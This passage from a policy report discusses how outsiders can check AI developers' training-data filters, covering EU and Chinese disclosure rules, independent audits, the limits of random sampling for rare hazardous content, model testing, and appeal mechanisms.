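The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the size and types of data, the main datasets, the website domains from which the developer took the most text, and how the developer removed illegal content. It has no compulsory question about content that is hazardous but legal, which includes most published virology. That may be why OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes removal methods only for illegal content.

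Regulators can ask for more than the public sees. On request, a developer has to give the Commission's AI Office technical documentation that covers how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered its data. The documentation only has to describe the data, though Ball and Hackemann call this a duty to disclose training methods and data to the authorities.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. Developers use it to describe, among other things, how they detect unsuitable sources, such as those with child abuse images. For the most advanced models, the code also commits companies to assess and reduce several severe risks, including CBRN weapons, and to report to the AI Office on how they did so. The code lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard but does not require it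 or define what to remove.

Chinese officials get more specific material. According to Bit Wise, companies that file a model with them have to submit their blocked keywords, data-labelling rules and test questions. Outside evaluators of Western models have much less information in 2026, at least from public documents, which typically mention filtering without defining what the filter removes. Some evaluators may see more under confidentiality agreements, but the public then has to trust their judgement.

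### Checking a filter without publishing it

Ball and Hackemann propose that developers release their policies, methods and data at least to independent auditors. An auditor could compare the written definition with what the classifier removed and report how well they match, without revealing any hazardous text. This would help most with a harm standard, because much of its meaning depends on the examples and the threshold.

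An audit's reliability depends on who carries it out. Under TC260's 2024 document, companies can assess themselves or hire an outside agency, and senior managers must sign a self-assessment. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically every company does its own assessment. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, also cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies could use prohibited data and hide it from regulators. To detect this, an auditor needs access to the data as well as the paperwork.

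Random sampling is simple and hard to manipulate if the auditor draws the sample, but it works badly for rare content. If a share *p* of the documents is hazardous, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is what it means for a sample of 4,000, the minimum in the Chinese standards:

| Hazardous share | Expected number in the sample | Chance of finding none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
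|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | Almost zero | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 67% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% | About 3 million |

China's sampling test suits pornography or political commentary, which are common on the web, much better than hazardous science. If one document in 10,000 explained how to make a weapon, a corpus that nobody had filtered for weapons would easily meet the test's 96 per cent pass rate. An auditor could find more hazardous documents with the same effort by concentrating on those that scored just below the classifier's threshold, but would then miss any that scored far below it.

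Testing the finished model doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Ball and Hackemann recommend it for companies beyond the reach of the law and for cases where the government is the censor. They note that existing censorship tests mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese politics or historical figures, and call for broader ones. When a model fails to answer a test question, it's hard to tell whether the developer filtered the subject out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, or had little text about the subject to begin with.

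Audits and tests look for patterns, while an appeal lets someone contest a particular decision. Bloomfield and colleagues include appeals in their proposal for a Pathogen Data Board, under which a scientist would know how a committee had classified a dataset. The Chinese standards require a channel for copyright complaints. In 2024, TC260 also recommended that outsiders be able to ask, for copyright reasons, how companies had used material in training, but the final services standard left this out. Neither national standard provides an appeal for someone who thinks a filter removed too much.

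Appeals can work even when a list is secret. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, gives internet companies a list of web pages that contain child sexual abuse images. It doesn't publish the list because people could use it to find those pages. In December 2008 it added a Wikipedia page that showed the cover of a 1976 rock album. Readers noticed they could not open the page, and within days the foundation reviewed its decision and took the page off the list.

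A training filter gives no such warning, and a user who gets a poor answer can't tell that the filter caused it. For appeals to be useful, the developer would have to tell people which subjects it had removed, or let them ask about particular documents. Answering many questions would gradually reveal where the boundary lies, so a developer might accept them only from researchers whose identity it had checked.
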